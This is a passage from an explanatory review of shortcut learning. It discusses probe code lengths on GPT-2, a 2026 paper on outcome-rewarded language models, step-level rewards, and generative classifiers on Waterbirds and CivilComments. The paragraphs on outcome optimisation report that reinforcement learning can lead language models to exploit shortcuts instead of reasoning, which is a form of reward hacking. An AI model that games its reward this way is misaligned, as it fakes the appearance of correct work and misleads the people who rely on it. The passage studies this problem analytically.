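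These numbers are total code lengths for a probe's labels. They include any uncertainty that remains after the probe has finished learning, unlike the lengths that Marty and colleagues estimate. They also depend on what the language model learned beforehand. If GPT-2 already represents a feature clearly, the probe needs few examples to find it, even if the feature would be complicated to compute from the raw text. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could similarly provide part of a causal rule's description before the labeled data arrive, leaving less to encode, but they did not test this.

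More recent work applies similar ideas to language models trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that such training favors shortcuts, which may involve sentence length or particular variable names, over genuine reasoning. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of examples needed to learn it, which again depends on the kind of model. They don't measure this complexity, but assume that it is much lower for shortcuts than for reasoning.

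They also assume that, in the training data, the reasoning gives no further information about the reward once the shortcut is known. Under that assumption, more data of the same kind can't help, as with any cue that never fails in training. But small exceptions can change this conclusion. In the parity example with exact labels, a cue that failed only 1% of the time lost to the causal rule after 544 examples.

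Chen and colleagues recommend rewarding each step of the reasoning as well as the answer. In terms of code length, this adds labels to predict, so a shortcut that gives only the final answer still leaves the step labels to encode. This works only if the intermediate steps have no shortcuts of their own, or at least if the generator and the model that checks its steps have different shortcuts.

### Training networks to model the inputs too

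Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested whether modeling the inputs as well as the labels makes networks less dependent on spurious cues. Their generative classifiers learn $P(X \mid Y)$ and predict the label from it by Bayes' rule. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier, and they also did better under changed conditions on the other four benchmarks. The most informative comparison trained the same network architecture with three objectives on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments. Learning only to predict the label from the text gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%. Learning to predict the text and then the label gave 35.4%, so modeling the inputs did not help by itself. Learning to predict the text *given* the label gave 61.4%, although overall accuracy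 fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Exact models of the joint distribution would all give the same label predictor, so the difference must come from how the networks approximate it. Finding the causal order can't explain the gain if people labeled the comments after reading them, because the successful network puts the label first. In a simulation with normally distributed features, however, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one, both on the training distribution and outside it, when Li and colleagues made the intended feature four times as variable.
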